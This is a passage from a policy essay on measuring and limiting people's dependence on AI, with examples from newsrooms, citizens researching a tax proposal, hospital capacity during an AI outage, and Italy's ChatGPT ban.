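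The newsroom should test itself, perhaps with help from a journalism school or a professional association, because a government that could declare reporters too dependent on AI to publish could easily silence critics. For the same reason, a poor result should lead to support, such as training and more time for checking. The editor could still require a second person to check sensitive stories.

#### The citizen

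Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote on a new tax may never have studied tax policy, and people relied on newspapers, parties and friends long before chatbots. It would be unreasonable to expect citizens to work everything out alone. A more modest standard is that they can, unaided, find out what the proposal would change, find a serious argument on each side and notice when an answer leaves one of those arguments out.

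Researchers can test part of this by giving a random sample of adults the official text of a tax proposal, letting them search without AI, and asking what the proposal would change. An examiner could mark those answers right or wrong. Grading people's conclusions about whether the tax is a good idea would mean grading their political views, because that question has no correct answer.

Independent researchers should do this work and keep the results anonymous, because a governing party has too much interest in who counts as competent. Southern US states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and a test of political dependence on AI could serve the same purpose, so no score should limit a person's right to vote or to use a chatbot.

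A threshold could still apply to the public as a whole. If the share of people who could find out what a proposal would do fell below a stated level, schools and election authorities could respond with lessons and clearer voter guides. Lawmakers could also place duties on the companies, such as showing where political answers come from. Biased answers are probably a greater danger to citizens than losing the chatbot, because a person may never find out that something is missing. Outside an election, most people could wait a few days for an answer.

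### Dependence across a society

One person's dependence matters less when others can step in. If a single doctor can't work without AI, a colleague can take over the patient, but no colleague is free to do so when every doctor in a region loses the same system at once.

Even if all its staff keep their unaided skills, an organisation may be unable to handle its usual workload without AI. A hospital might treat 100 patients a day with AI but only 60 without it, even though every member of staff would pass an unaided test. An outage as long as the June withdrawal, about 19 days, would leave 760 patients waiting. Testing staff individually would not reveal this shortfall. The hospital would have to measure how much work it could do with the AI off and decide which patients to treat first. Most organisations can measure their capacity without AI by running a drill.

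Almost nobody on a cruise ship can navigate by the stars, but the passengers are safe if a few officers can. A society can therefore let most people lose a skill if enough people keep it, are spread across the places that need them and can teach others. A count of qualified people may overstate how many could help, because some may be out of practice, as many Navy navigators seem to be with the sextant.

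Shared errors can be harder to notice than shared outages. When one newspaper misreports a tax proposal, readers of other papers may notice and correct it. If most people ask the same chatbot, or several chatbots that make the same mistake, the error can reach them all before anyone with a different source objects. Each person may rely on AI for only one small question, which would not count as dangerous dependence on any individual test.

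Italy's ban on ChatGPT is the closest measured example of a whole country losing one AI system, and it reduced developers' output by only 6.4 percent. ChatGPT was a few months old at the time, so nearly all of those developers had learned to program before it existed. A ban of the same length today would also affect people who have never worked without such a tool, like the student who doubted she could finish a coding assignment alone.
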